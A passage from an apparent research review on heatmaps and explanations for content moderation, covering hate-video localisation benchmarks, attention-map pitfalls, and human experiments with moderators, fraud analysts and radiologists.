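Standard attention finds supporting digits fairly well, and in the four-bags test it does as well as CAR-MIL. It is weak on opposing digits, because low attention can mean either that a digit opposes the verdict or that it is irrelevant. If the average gives both kinds equal weight, standard attention scores only about 46 for opposing digits in the pairs test and 19 in the four-bags test. Additive patch scores have a sign and handle both kinds about equally well, but their four-bags results varied widely between training runs (standard deviation about 15 points).

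In a live room, opposing evidence might be a streamer's remark that the job training is free and nobody should pay in advance. On an attention heatmap, that remark could be as dark as a greeting.

### Hateful videos with marked segments

Real violations have less clear boundaries than planted ones. For HateClipSeg, Wang and colleagues searched YouTube and BitChute, a lightly moderated video site, for more than 100 hateful terms. They collected 4,745 videos and kept the 435 that a fine-tuned model classified as hateful. Software then cut these videos into 11,714 segments, mostly at the ends of sentences and, in long silences, at scene changes. Ten students marked the segments that were hateful, insulting, sexual, violent or about self-harm, all of which count as "offensive".

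The annotators in each pair worked separately, discussed their disagreements, and then worked separately again. Their agreement on which segments were offensive, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), rose from 0.715 before the discussions to 0.757 afterwards. Agreement on whole videos rose from 0.791 to 0.817. The figures from before the discussions are a better guide to how clear the task is, since the annotators had influenced each other by the second round. Even with fixed boundaries, trained people disagreed about some segments, so no heatmap could match every annotator perfectly.

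Wang and colleagues then trained ActionFormer, a model for locating actions in videos, on the segment labels. The table shows its results on the test videos when it combined pictures, speech and sound.

| Minimum tIoU for a hit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45.4% | 84.2% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 39.2% | 72.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.7 | 22.6% | 42.0% | 29.4% |

The model usually finds the right area but not the exact boundaries. The loose threshold matters more for a moderator, but the 59% is less impressive than it looks because offensive segments make up 45% of the collection. If the test treats each segment as a separate target, a program that cut the videos with the same software and flagged every segment would have a precision of about 45%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 62%, which the trained model does not beat at any threshold. Localisation tests are more informative when violations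 are rare, like the planted comments in a scam room.

Classifying segments remains difficult even when their boundaries are known. A fine-tuned language model with 11 billion parameters, which received one frame and the transcript of each segment, reached a macro-F1 of 69.5% (the average of the F1 scores for offensive and normal segments). Wang and colleagues suggest that short segments often lack the context needed to recognise subtle hate. In a test that imitated live streaming, another model received only the previous 32 seconds and reached a macro-F1 of 62.8%. It missed 47% of the offensive moments, and 35% of its alerts were wrong.

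Wang, Raharja and colleagues (2026) developed this line of work into *SafeLens*, a tool for moderators that they demonstrated at the AAAI conference. A language model trained on HateClipSeg labels each segment of an uploaded video. The moderator sees a timeline of the flagged segments, each with a confidence score, a category and a one-sentence reason, and can jump to any of them. One highlight in the demonstration combines several events into a two-minute window, which is longer than a Douyin timeslot. The paper reports no accuracy figures or tests with moderators.

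### Learning from whole-video labels

All the HateClipSeg models learned from segment labels. Whole-video labels are less informative because much of a hateful video may be harmless. Yang and colleagues found that about 33% of the running time of HateMM's hateful videos lies outside the marked segments. Classifiers that used clean segments had macro-F1 scores 19.34% and 30.45% higher than those that used whole videos. These figures measure how coarse labels affect classification, not how accurately a heatmap would locate the violation.

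MultiHateLoc, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), learns to locate hate within videos using only whole-video labels. It gives every frame a probability based on pictures, sound and speech, and training concentrates on the frames with the highest probabilities. A few correct frames can be enough to classify a video, so the model has little incentive to find the rest of a hateful passage. A moderator might not mind, as long as those few frames are hateful.

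*Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (Sun, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents LELA, another approach, which needs no training. Models first describe a video's pictures, on-screen text, music and events in words. A separate language model then combines each description with the speech and scores it from 0 to 1, and the highest score becomes the frame's score. This is relevant to CS-VAR, whose patch scores imitate a language model's judgements. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With only a request for a score, the model's AUC was 0.56, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Adding a definition of hate and an instruction to reason first raised it to 0.68.

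With all the descriptions, LELA reached an AUC of 0.73 and an average precision of 0.68 on HateMM. The paper's main comparison swaps these two figures. LELA used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and did worse with smaller models, so a current model would probably do better.

However, LELA's average precision of 0.68 over all frames does not show whether it finds hateful moments or only hateful videos. HateMM has about 43 hours of video, of which 12.45 are marked as hateful, so ranking the frames at random would score about 0.29. The hateful videos last 18.46 hours in total. A classifier that identified all of them and coloured each one red from beginning to end would score 12.45 / 18.46 ≈ 0.67 without locating any hateful moments. LELA is not a perfect classifier, so it may well locate some hate within videos. Scoring each hateful video separately and averaging the results would test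 this.

*DeHate*, a collection of 6,689 videos with marked segments, would allow a harder test because it distinguishes explicit from implicit hate. Implicit hate is closer to the live-room scams, where no single comment has to break a rule.

A platform could also mark live rooms itself. If two moderators each read 200 average rooms independently, at a rate of one action every two seconds, they would need about 155 hours in total. They should mark groups of patches as well as single ones, and note whether the patches in each group are suspicious only in combination. Otherwise two moderators who understood a scam the same way might mark different patches, one choosing the pitch and the other the testimonials.

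### Hot spots where nothing is wrong

NDCG and average precision are undefined for a room without marked patches, because both formulas divide by zero. A test that averages them over rooms therefore has to leave out every normal room. A heatmap could score perfectly on it and still highlight harmless comments in every normal room flagged by mistake.

Attention heatmaps can highlight regions in normal items. In *DTFD-MIL* (2022), Zhang, Meng and colleagues compared heatmaps for parts of five tissue slides, some with tumours and some without. They report that the attention maps of tumour-free slides always had strong false hot regions, but they show this on examples and do not count how often it happens.

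Part of the cause is the way researchers draw the maps. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, rescale attention within each slide:

brightness = (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min).

The patch with the most attention always gets a brightness of 1, whatever the slide contains. In a normal room with 200 patches, all the weights might lie between 0.004 and 0.006, but the heatmap would still run from black to full brightness.

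Zhang and colleagues propose using gradients to derive a tumour probability for each patch. Most of the false hot regions disappeared when they used it. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they removed patches with probabilities around 0.5 from its maps but not from the attention maps. The principle is still sound, because a probability, like CS-VAR's patch scores, need not be high anywhere in a normal item.

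### Is a highlight statistically significant?

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, developed a test for whether a highlighted patch differs from normal ones by more than chance. It begins with a fixed attention threshold, which only 5% of patches from a separate set of normal slides exceed. For each patch above the threshold, the method finds the three most similar patches in a reference set of normal tissue and picks the most central of them for comparison. It then measures the distance

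T = ‖x − x_ref‖ / (√2 σ),

where x and x_ref are the vectors of the two patches and σ is the size of the random noise in each number.

An ordinary significance test would be invalid because the model has already picked out the patch as unusual. Among thousands of normal patches, a few will look unusual by chance. The researchers therefore use selective inference, which compares the distance only with cases in which the procedure would have made the same choices:

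p = P(T ≥ observed distance | same highlighted patch, same reference patch).

In simulations with normal data and a very strict attention threshold, the ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while the new test's false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

On real slides, 3.7% of 297 highlighted patches from normal slides were significant, compared with 57.0% of 1,962 from slides with large tumours. The fixed threshold had already highlighted far fewer patches on normal slides, about 10 per slide across 30 slides, compared with 218 per slide across the 9 tumour slides. A platform could copy this step with little effort by setting the brightness scale on known normal rooms and leaving it unchanged.

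The significance test could rule out many of the remaining highlights. If a normal room had ten highlights, each with an independent 3.7% chance of being significant, it would have a 31% chance of at least one false positive. Of the 140 normal rooms that a moderator might see for each risky one, about 96 would have no significant highlight. The real number would probably be lower, because rooms enter the queue when the model scores them as unusual.

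A significant patch differs from normal ones, but it need not be a violation. A viewer who sends 20 gifts in a minute out of enthusiasm could produce a significant patch, while the test could miss a planted testimonial in everyday language because it resembles honest ones. Hashimoto and colleagues did not calculate how many of the significant patches contained tumour tissue. They also assumed the noise is the same in every direction, and tested only a simple model in which each patch's attention rating depends on that patch alone. In AC-MIL the rating also depends on other users' actions, so the calculation would have to cover the whole room.

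### When a heatmap is faithful but wrong, or right but unfaithful

A faithful heatmap misses the violation when the model predicts the correct label from something else. Pathologists distinguish some breast cancers by whether the cells grow in ducts or in single-file strands. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) kept the patches of breast cancer slides unchanged but shuffled their positions. Several models classified the slides almost as well as before, including a Transformer that was supposed to use the layout. These models relied mostly on which kinds of tissue were present, so a faithful heatmap would highlight that tissue rather than the arrangement a pathologist would mark.

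A platform could shuffle the times of the viewers' actions in the same way. If the risk scores barely changed, the model would not be using timing, so moderators should not take bright patches as evidence that accounts coordinated their timing.

Shortcuts can also produce good localisation scores. Yang and colleagues found that the hateful segments in HateMM contain far more slurs than the rest of those videos and are louder on average. A heatmap of slurs, or even of volume, would probably beat chance on this collection, but it would fail on a calm speaker who uses coded language. Tests should therefore include such simple heatmaps for comparison.

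A faithful but inaccurate heatmap can mislead a reviewer when the alarm is correct but the highlights show only harmless activity. Suppose the heatmap misses the violation in 30% of risky rooms and highlights only harmless activity in all the normal ones. With 140 normal rooms for each risky room, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm with harmless highlights would be right 99.8% of the time, but would let 30% of the violations through. Mistakes would be so rare that the reviewer would learn to trust the highlights. Random checks of whole rooms could reveal the missed violations.

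An accurate but unfaithful heatmap helps reviewers find the violation in rooms that reach the queue, but it can hide why other rooms don't reach it. If CS-VAR marked fake testimonials but scored rooms by their bursts of likes, a scam without those bursts could get a low risk score, and reviewers would never see the testimonials marked on its heatmap. The platform could catch some of these rooms by also flagging any room with several high patch scores.

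## Experiments with people moderating content

Nobody has published an experiment in which moderators use a heatmap of a live room. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged posts, comments or videos while software pointed out the suspicious parts. This help made one group of professional moderators faster, but it caused a group of reviewers recruited online to miss more violations.

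### Tagged phrases and professional moderators

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 Snapchat moderators on 2,400 English text posts each. For a third of the posts, the moderators saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the general rule the post supposedly broke. For the rest, coloured tags marked phrases in the post and named their role. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

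The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of 18.14 seconds, while the general rules saved nothing. Moderators worked at very different speeds, from 6.58 to 45.03 seconds per post without help, so the researchers fitted a model that gives each moderator a separate baseline:

time = b₀ + b₁ × setting + b₂ × length + m + error.

The setting is 1 with tags and 0 without, the length is that of the post, and m is the moderator's deviation from the average. The estimate of b₁ was −1.34 seconds, with a standard error of 0.32. Nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. The three slower moderators all worked on the tagged posts first and may still have been getting used to the material, which differed from what Snapchat's moderators usually see.

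Saving about a second per post matters because platforms have too few moderators. Tonneau and colleagues simulated how many moderators it would take to prevent most of the exposure to hateful tweets. It would take roughly 1,000 for tweets in German and at least ten times as many for tweets in Arabic. If moderators spent 7.4% less time per post, 1,000 of them could do the work of about 1,080.

In a survey after the experiment, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags, and 60% said they had used them consistently. Only 8% said they had used the general rules consistently, while 80% had looked at the rules only when in doubt and 12% had ignored them. This is unsurprising, since experienced moderators know the rules and mainly need to find the phrase that breaks one.

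The tags came from human annotators, because the best available model had an F1 of only about 53%. Calabrese and colleagues then deliberately added mistakes, so that in each setting 10% of the posts were harmless and another 10% were hateful but had a wrong explanation. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of tags that are usually right, which no model could supply at the time.

Accuracy did not change significantly, even on the harmless posts. But only a tenth of the sample was harmless, so the 25 moderators each judged just 80 harmless posts per setting, or 2,000 in total. If moderators are right about 80% of the time, a drop of up to about 2.5 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. In a queue with 140 normal rooms for every risky one, that would mean three or four more wrong decisions for each real violation.

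### Highlights that changed the mistakes

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) got a much less encouraging result from a larger experiment, reported in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. In August 2018, they recruited 480 people through the online job market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed what share of an earlier group of 54 people had found each comment toxic, choosing between four equal ranges from 0 to 100%.

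The model was a recurrent neural network from 2018 that selected words from a comment and then scored the comment from those words alone. The highlights marked the selected words, so they included everything that the scoring step used. The researchers chose many comments that the model had misjudged. It picked the correct range for only 37.5% of the comments in their sample, compared with 86% of ordinary comments. They argued that highlights are useful only if people overrule the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and that testing this requires a sample with many mistakes.

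| Help with the comment | Correct range | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments judged toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but highlights alone significantly increased the share of toxic comments that people missed and reduced the share of harmless comments that they judged toxic. The model highlights little or nothing in comments it classifies as harmless. Participants seldom questioned the absence of highlights but were more willing to reject a highlight that looked unconvincing. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the marked words and neglected the rest of the comment.

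Highlights did not reduce over-reliance either. Participants agreed with the model's prediction 43.2% of the time when they had no help, 53.5% when they saw the prediction, and 53.3% when they also saw highlights. Adding highlights did save them about two seconds per comment.

Highlights could help when most rooms in the queue are false alarms. At the rates in the table, moderators would wrongly judge about 25 of 140 normal rooms to be risky without highlights, and about 19 with them. But the chance of missing the one risky room would rise from 28% to 35%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed scam does compared with six wrongly stopped streams. The rates may not apply to such a queue, because half of the comments in the experiment were toxic, and people make different mistakes when they expect violations to be rare.

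Participants did about as well with a much simpler highlighter that marked words from a fixed list (51.8% with the correct range). A computationally demanding heatmap therefore has to outperform a word list in an experiment with people, as well as in tests of localisation accuracy.

### Explanations in words

A highlight shows readers where to look, but they must still work out what is wrong. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested whether a written explanation works better. They asked 454 Mechanical Turk workers to judge 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten contained subtle prejudice, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The last two groups were hard posts that a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa had got wrong.

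The workers saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 (an OpenAI model from 2022), one written by the researchers, only the name of the group that the post supposedly targeted, or no explanation. An explanation could also contain reasons why a post was acceptable, for example that it contained swearing but no prejudice.

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless posts that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, and they were correct for only six of the ten. When GPT-3.5 wrongly described one toxic post as harmless, the share of workers who judged the post correctly fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. On a different post, a correct explanation raised the share by about 20 points.

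GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably explain more of these posts correctly, so the researchers' explanations may now better indicate what software can achieve. But a better model's remaining mistakes could be just as persuasive, and ten posts of each kind are too few to show how often that would happen.

The explanations also slowed people down, raising the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Naming only the targeted group slowed them almost as much and didn't make them more accurate. Snapchat's moderators, however, became faster with tags that included the target. Those tags also showed where in the post the attack was, and the moderators were professionals, so the two experiments aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

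In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) compared a written explanation with a verdict alone. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they fixed the analysis before collecting the data. The 232 participants each read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and decided whether the last reply in each was toxic. The correct answer was the majority verdict of a large group of annotators. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group of these annotators, and for most conversations they also received one of three kinds of AI help.

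Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help, 48.2% when they saw a model's bare prediction of "toxic" or "not toxic", and 48.0% when they saw a list of patterns that generally go with toxicity, such as insults. The fourth condition used ComplLLM, a version of the small language model Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to pick out useful evidence. It named a pattern, quoted a short excerpt and added a one-sentence explanation, and accuracy rose to 60.9% (95% interval 56.7% to 65.1%).

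ComplLLM looks for evidence that adds to what the reader already knows. If A(Z) is the highest accuracy that anyone could reach from the existing verdict Z alone, and A(Z, S) is the highest accuracy with the evidence S as well, then the value of the evidence is

V = A(Z, S) − A(Z).

Evidence that only repeats the existing verdict has a value of zero, even if it is relevant. On these conversations, ComplLLM's evidence raised A(Z) from 84.7% to 87.8%, so V was about 3 percentage points.

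A weakness of the experiment is that participants without further help did no better than chance. They would have been right about 85% of the time by copying the annotators' verdict, unless the conversations in the experiment were unusually hard. The excerpts therefore improved very poor judgements, which is weak evidence that they would help a competent moderator. The benefit also varied a lot between people, and according to the fitted statistical model, roughly one participant in six gained nothing or did worse.

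Still, the principle is useful for live rooms. A moderator who opens a flagged room already knows that the model rated it risky, so evidence against the alarm may help more than another suspicious comment. One of ComplLLM's patterns is that the chatbot "offers safe alternative", which counts against toxicity. Similarly, a streamer's remark that the job training is free would count against a scam.

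### Deciding in advance where to trust the model

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 Mechanical Turk workers wrote rules for when to trust a classifier, instead of judging comments one by one. Each rule was a keyword, and the system reported a comment only if it contained the keyword and the classifier labeled it toxic. The researchers judged the rules mainly by their precision.

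The classifier was based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and was trained on Wikipedia comments. The researchers tested the rules on other Wikipedia comments and on Reddit comments, where the classifier was much less accurate. Adding the rules made the classifier more precise on both sites. The combination also did better than keywords alone on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit.

Some participants also saw highlights of the words behind each prediction, which did not improve their rules. Others also saw a list of the words that the model relied on most often. The list helped them write rules faster but led to worse results on Reddit than predictions alone. It included a common swear word that is often harmless on Reddit but is a fairly reliable sign on Wikipedia of an attack.

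Lai and colleagues used an earlier version of their model to report comments in a Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms. Moderators might cooperate for longer if the platform let them record where a model tends to fail. For live rooms, they might write a rule to trust bright patches where someone directs viewers to an outside account, and to distrust those that contain only likes and gifts. Scammers often change their stories, so moderators would have to revise these rules regularly.

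### Risk along a video's timeline

The tools most similar to a live-room heatmap show risk over the course of a video. *VideoModerator* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents one for shopping streams that have already ended. A timeline under the video marks suspicious periods in one of four colours, each for a type of violation, such as false advertising or the sale of protected animals. The scores come from image-recognition models and from checking the streamer's speech against a list of risky words.

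The researchers first added only the timeline to an e-commerce company's existing tool, and 80 professional moderators used it for a working week. Compared with the company's historical figures, the moderators reviewed 22.1% more videos in the same time and missed 81% fewer violations.

These effects are very large, but no group worked without the timeline during the same week, so the moderators' awareness of the trial or a change in the videos could explain part of them. Moderators from the same pool reviewed a tenth of the videos a second time to count missed violations. If the second reviewers also used the timeline, both reviewers might overlook a violation that it did not mark, and nobody would count it as missed.

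Tang and colleagues then tested the full tool, which also groups similar frames into scenes and charts the risky words. Only two of the 12 volunteers had experience related to moderation. The volunteers took 32.5 seconds per video with 72% accuracy using the new tool, compared with 39.6 seconds and 62% using a standard one. The moderators in the pilot had each reviewed more than 10,000 short clips a day, or about one every three seconds in an eight-hour shift, so the volunteers' task was quite different from professional work.

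The timeline probably contributed little to the volunteers' results. They consulted it mainly when they had found nothing suspicious elsewhere, and most preferred the risk marks attached to the pictures. Moderators might also rarely use a live-room heatmap if they had to switch between coloured cells and a separate list of comments. Showing the most suspicious comment inside each bright cell would avoid this switching.

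The models had flagged one normal test video by mistake. Participants spent longer on it with the new tool because they tried to work out whether the models were right. With the standard tool, they decided quickly and about as accurately. This was a single video, but moderators see this kind most often in a queue full of false alarms.

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports a better-controlled study at Google, with two displays. The first display showed a line graph of the risk along the video for each of seven policies. The second added ready-made segments for 18 policies, which reviewers could accept or reject individually. A neural network computed the scores from the pictures and sound of short segments. Two reviewers from a pool of 400 judged each video, and one of 150 more experienced reviewers supplied the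 reference verdict.

| Comparison | Videos | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph vs no help, ordinary videos | 3,456 | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Graph and segments vs graph, ordinary videos | 2,914 | +10.0% | +5.6% |
| Graph vs no help, videos with suspected violations | 3,319 | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Graph and segments vs graph, videos with suspected violations | 682 | +7.0% | +14.3% |

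(The changes are relative, so an increase of 10% would raise a precision of 50% to 55%. The paper does not report the underlying levels.)

Both displays apparently helped, although the paper gives no margins of error. The recall figure in the last row is especially uncertain, because only 13% to 20% of such videos contained violations, or roughly 90 to 136 of the 682. Some of the second display's gains may come from its wider coverage. For violence, the number of policies rose from two to nine, and recall rose by 35%. If the graph had covered the same policies, it might have done nearly as well.

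The graph reduced review time by 14% for videos with violations that were longer than ten minutes, and by 20% for those longer than 30 minutes. Adding segments made reviews 3% longer again, but reviewers marked 24% more violating segments per video. Long recordings seem to benefit most, which is encouraging for live rooms.

Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign that reviewers relied too much on the suggestions. Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested segments, close to the designers' minimum of 40% precision. This acceptance rate is weak evidence on its own, because reviewers who accepted 35% of the segments at random would produce the same figure. Stronger evidence is that 56% of the violating segments that reviewers submitted did not overlap with any suggestion, so the reviewers must have kept looking elsewhere. The experienced reviewers may also have seen the suggestions, which would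 make the two groups more likely to agree even when the model was wrong.

Newer video tools often come without such tests. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026) describes a model that finds fraud in short videos and gives reviewers the time interval to check. The videos last 106 seconds on average, so the interval could save time, but the paper explicitly does not claim a measured saving. In a sample of the model's errors, 41% were wrong only about the interval's boundaries, so a reviewer would still reach the right clip. Another 34% were events that the model missed, such as a QR code that appeared for less than a second, and reviewers who watched only the suggested intervals would miss them too.

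### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in who did the reviewing, how common violations were and how often the help was wrong.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Items with violations | Mistakes in the help | Effect on accuracy | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues, tags | Professionals | 90% | 20% of posts | No significant change | 7.4% less |
| Carton and colleagues, highlights alone | Crowdworkers | 50% | 62.5% of the model's predictions | No significant change, but more missed violations | No significant change |
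| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Crowdworkers | One to two thirds | 5 of 30 explanations | +2.4 points on subtly toxic posts | 4 to 5 seconds more |
| Guo and colleagues, excerpts | Crowdworkers | Not stated | Not stated | +11 points | Not stated |
| Deodhar and colleagues, graph on suspected videos | Professionals | 13–20% | About 65% of segments rejected (second display) | Precision and recall both about 4% higher | 14–20% less on long videos with violations |

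Professionals who already make the right decision can only get faster, while crowdworkers have more room to improve their accuracy. This explains much of the contrast between the Snapchat experiment and *BIASX*, but not the results at Google, where professionals also became more accurate. They had to apply hundreds of policies to long videos in limited time, so they could easily miss a violation that they would have recognised if they had seen it. A heatmap is likely to improve accuracy where violations are hard to find, as they often are in a live room. It should help less when the moderator has already read the suspicious comment and has to decide whether it breaks a rule.

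Whether following the help improves accuracy depends on how often the help is wrong. Snapchat's moderators could usually trust the tags, so it made sense to use them as a shortcut. In the experiment by Carton and colleagues, the model was wrong so often that relying on it could not improve accuracy. The Google study is the most relevant to a moderation queue because most of the suspected videos were normal and the mistakes came from a working model.

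The form of the help probably matters as well. Snapchat's tags, Google's segments and ComplLLM's excerpts all showed where the problem was and what kind of problem it might be. The highlights that failed to improve accuracy showed only where to look, as do the published heatmaps of AC-MIL and CS-VAR. None of these experiments compared the same highlights with and without naming the possible problem, so it is unclear how much naming it contributes.

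### From posts to a grid of users and timeslots

Participants in the text experiments could see the whole post, and highlights only influenced how carefully they read each part. A live room, at about 23 minutes on average, contains far more than a moderator can read, so a heatmap could save much more than 7.4% of the time. Moderators could also miss more. People overlooked unmarked insults in comments that took ten seconds to read, and they would probably pay even less attention to hundreds of dark patches they had to open one by one.

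Moderators who open only the bright patches can miss violations that arise from a combination of parts. For *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026), researchers collected videos whose parts look harmless separately. One group watched the whole videos and recognised 94% to 98% of the harmful ones. Another group saw only the parts, in shuffled order, and recognised 2.5% to 6.3%. The researchers chose these videos to demonstrate this problem, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary violations. But the handicraft scam, with its harmless-looking pitch and testimonials, is this type of violation.

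When a moderator opens a bright patch, the heatmap should therefore also show everything else that happened at that time. An average timeslot contains about 39 actions, which take about 80 seconds to read. A moderator could read three timeslots in four minutes and see who replied to whom, although a testimonial and the pitch it supports may be further apart in time.

*Needling Through the Threads* (2025) studies a setting closer to a room with many participants. It presents Needle, which adds toxicity scores and highlights to branching discussions on Reddit. Moderators who tried it said it reduced their mental effort and helped them find comments that nobody had reported. The researchers did not measure how long the moderators took, and favourable comments are weak evidence of better decisions. In *BIASX*, 77% of the workers who saw GPT-3.5's explanations said these made them more aware of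 subtle stereotypes, although the explanations were wrong for four of the ten subtly toxic posts.

None of these experiments asked people to decide which of several accounts to suspend, as a moderator of the gambling room would have to. Results for posts or whole videos cannot show how often highlights would make honest viewers look guilty. An experiment with live rooms would have to record the decision about each account as well as about the stream.

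It would also need many rooms. Suppose a heatmap raised the share of missed violations from 28% to 35%, as highlights did for Carton and colleagues. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, moderators would have to judge about 570 risky rooms with the heatmap and another 570 without it. With one risky room among every 141 flagged, each group would have to review about 80,000 rooms. At four minutes per room, that would take about 30 moderators a month for each group, which a large platform could manage but a university could not. University researchers would have to add risky rooms to the sample, but moderators who find a violation in every second room may treat a heatmap quite differently from those who find about one a day.

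## Experiments with doctors and fraud analysts

Fraud analysts and radiologists work much like moderators. They open a case that software has scored, sometimes with the suspicious parts highlighted, and must quickly accept or reject the software's assessment. Several experiments also include results on how these professionals decided when the software was wrong.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

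Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, studied three professionals who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, so the analysts mainly see those in between. At first they saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address. Later they also saw the model's risk score, and finally an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six details that had affected the score most, in red if they had raised it and in green if they had lowered it. Three methods were used to produce the explanations: SHAP, TreeInterpreter (which follows a payment through the model's decision trees) and LIME (which fits a simple formula to the model's scores for altered payments).

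The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. But half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally saw, so the result may not be a good reason to add explanations wherever analysts see a score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments per condition instead of 200 or 300, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random details and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

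| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
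| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random details | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The last column compares the revenue lost through wrong decisions with what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, the formula is

loss = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate payments) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments).

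An approved fraud costs three times its value because it also attracts more fraud and penalties from card companies. A wrongly blocked payment costs less because the customer may pay another way. The 4 in the denominator represents the sale and the customer's expected future purchases.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. An analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, better than in any condition of the experiment, but would lose about 13% of revenue if all payments had the same value. LIME had the highest accuracy and also the largest loss, because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments but missed more frauds. (The differences in revenue between the score alone and the explanations were not significant.)

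In the 2022 experiment the score saved 28 seconds per payment without a significant change in revenue. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts deciding more cases themselves. The score cut the share of cases they passed to a senior analyst from 5.9% to 2.2%, and each of these cases added a ten-minute penalty to the recorded time. Explanations added 6 to 16 seconds without significantly improving accuracy, fraud detection or revenue. Analysts did about as well when the explanations showed random details, although they rated these much lower. Real explanations made analysts feel more certain. With LIME they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score.

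Part of the contrast between the two experiments comes from the share of payments that were fraudulent. If 15% of the payments in the 2021 experiment had been fraudulent and the analysts had made each kind of mistake at the same rate, their accuracy would have been 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would then have looked better than no help. This adjustment doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect few frauds may judge badly when half the cases are fraudulent. The drop in 2021 could also be due to chance, as its p-value was 0.08. Both experiments relied on three people who went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results.

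The analysts said in interviews that explanations would help more if the interface used them to bring the relevant information forward, so they didn't have to scan the whole payment. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested something similar with alerts about possible computer intrusions. When the tool pointed to relevant features once, participants classified 86.5% of alerts correctly in an average of 142 seconds, compared with 65.4% in 187 seconds without it. They recognised none of the false alarms without the tool and 53.8% with this guidance. The percentages fit a group of 13 people, so 53.8% may represent only seven correct answers. Repeated guidance did not improve accuracy over no guidance.

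### What doctors do when the model is wrong

Medical experiments show that over-reliance can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The harm from wrong suggestions is somewhat smaller than these gaps, because correct suggestions probably also raised accuracy.

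That experiment doesn't separate the effect of a highlight from the effect of a verdict. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality, first without AI feedback, then with a heatmap, and finally with the model's verdict and a confidence figure added.

| Model's verdict | Accuracy before any help | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
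|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
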